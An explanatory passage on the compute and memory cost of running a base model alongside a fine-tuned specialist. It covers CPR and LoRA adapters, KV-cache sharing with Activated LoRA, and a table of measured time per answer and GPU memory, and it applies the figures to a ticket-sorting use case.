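The adapter has to stay separate if the two models are to be combined, because merging it leaves only the adapted output. The frozen layers then process the text twice, as they do for the KL penalty during training, but now for every answer. This roughly doubles the computation, and the adapter's own multiplications are a minor part of the total.

Memory use depends on how the software stores the two models. Ki and colleagues measured memory use with Gemma3-4B on school mathematics. In one version of CPR they tested, the specialist was a LoRA adapter over a single shared set of frozen weights.

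| Setup | Time per answer | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 1.00 | 8.07 |
| Half-and-half average, two full models | 1.89 | 16.21 |
| CPR, two full models | 1.40 | 16.60 |
| CPR, one model with a LoRA adapter | 1.49 | 8.83 |

Sharing the frozen weights nearly halved memory use. The LoRA version of CPR was somewhat less accurate than the version with a fully fine-tuned specialist, scoring 53.4% against 56.1% on mathematics and 60.3% against 61.4% on general tests. Both versions scored above the base model on the general tests.

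CPR saves time by leaving the specialist idle and then processing all the tokens it missed in one batch, which reduces waiting time more than total computation. Song and colleagues report that IMSM generated 5 to 8% fewer tokens per second than LoRA alone. This is a much smaller slowdown than the 89% extra time in Ki and colleagues' half-and-half runs, probably because IMSM's two passes ran in parallel on hardware with spare capacity. A busy server lacks that capacity, so the extra pass would reduce the number of requests it can handle.

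The remaining extra memory is used by the cache, where a model saves results for each token it has read so that it doesn't have to process the text again. An ordinary adapter changes those results, so the adapted and base models need separate caches. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that switches on only after a marker near the end of the prompt. The cached results before the marker are identical in both models, so the models can share them. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens before the marker and 20 after it, the adapted model can produce its first token with roughly a hundredth of the attention computation that ordinary LoRA needs, because ordinary LoRA has to read the whole prompt again. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds this sharing to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The adapter has to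 be trained in this form from the start.

Feng and colleagues returned to one pass by training a single model on text that their cooperating models had written together. This takes another round of fine-tuning, which could bring back some of the forgetting.

For ticket sorting, the extra computation may not matter much. Each model reads the ticket once and scores two labels, so the second pass adds about as much work as sorting one more ticket. Running both models would take far more computation on long replies such as contract summaries, but the company would want the base model alone for those anyway.
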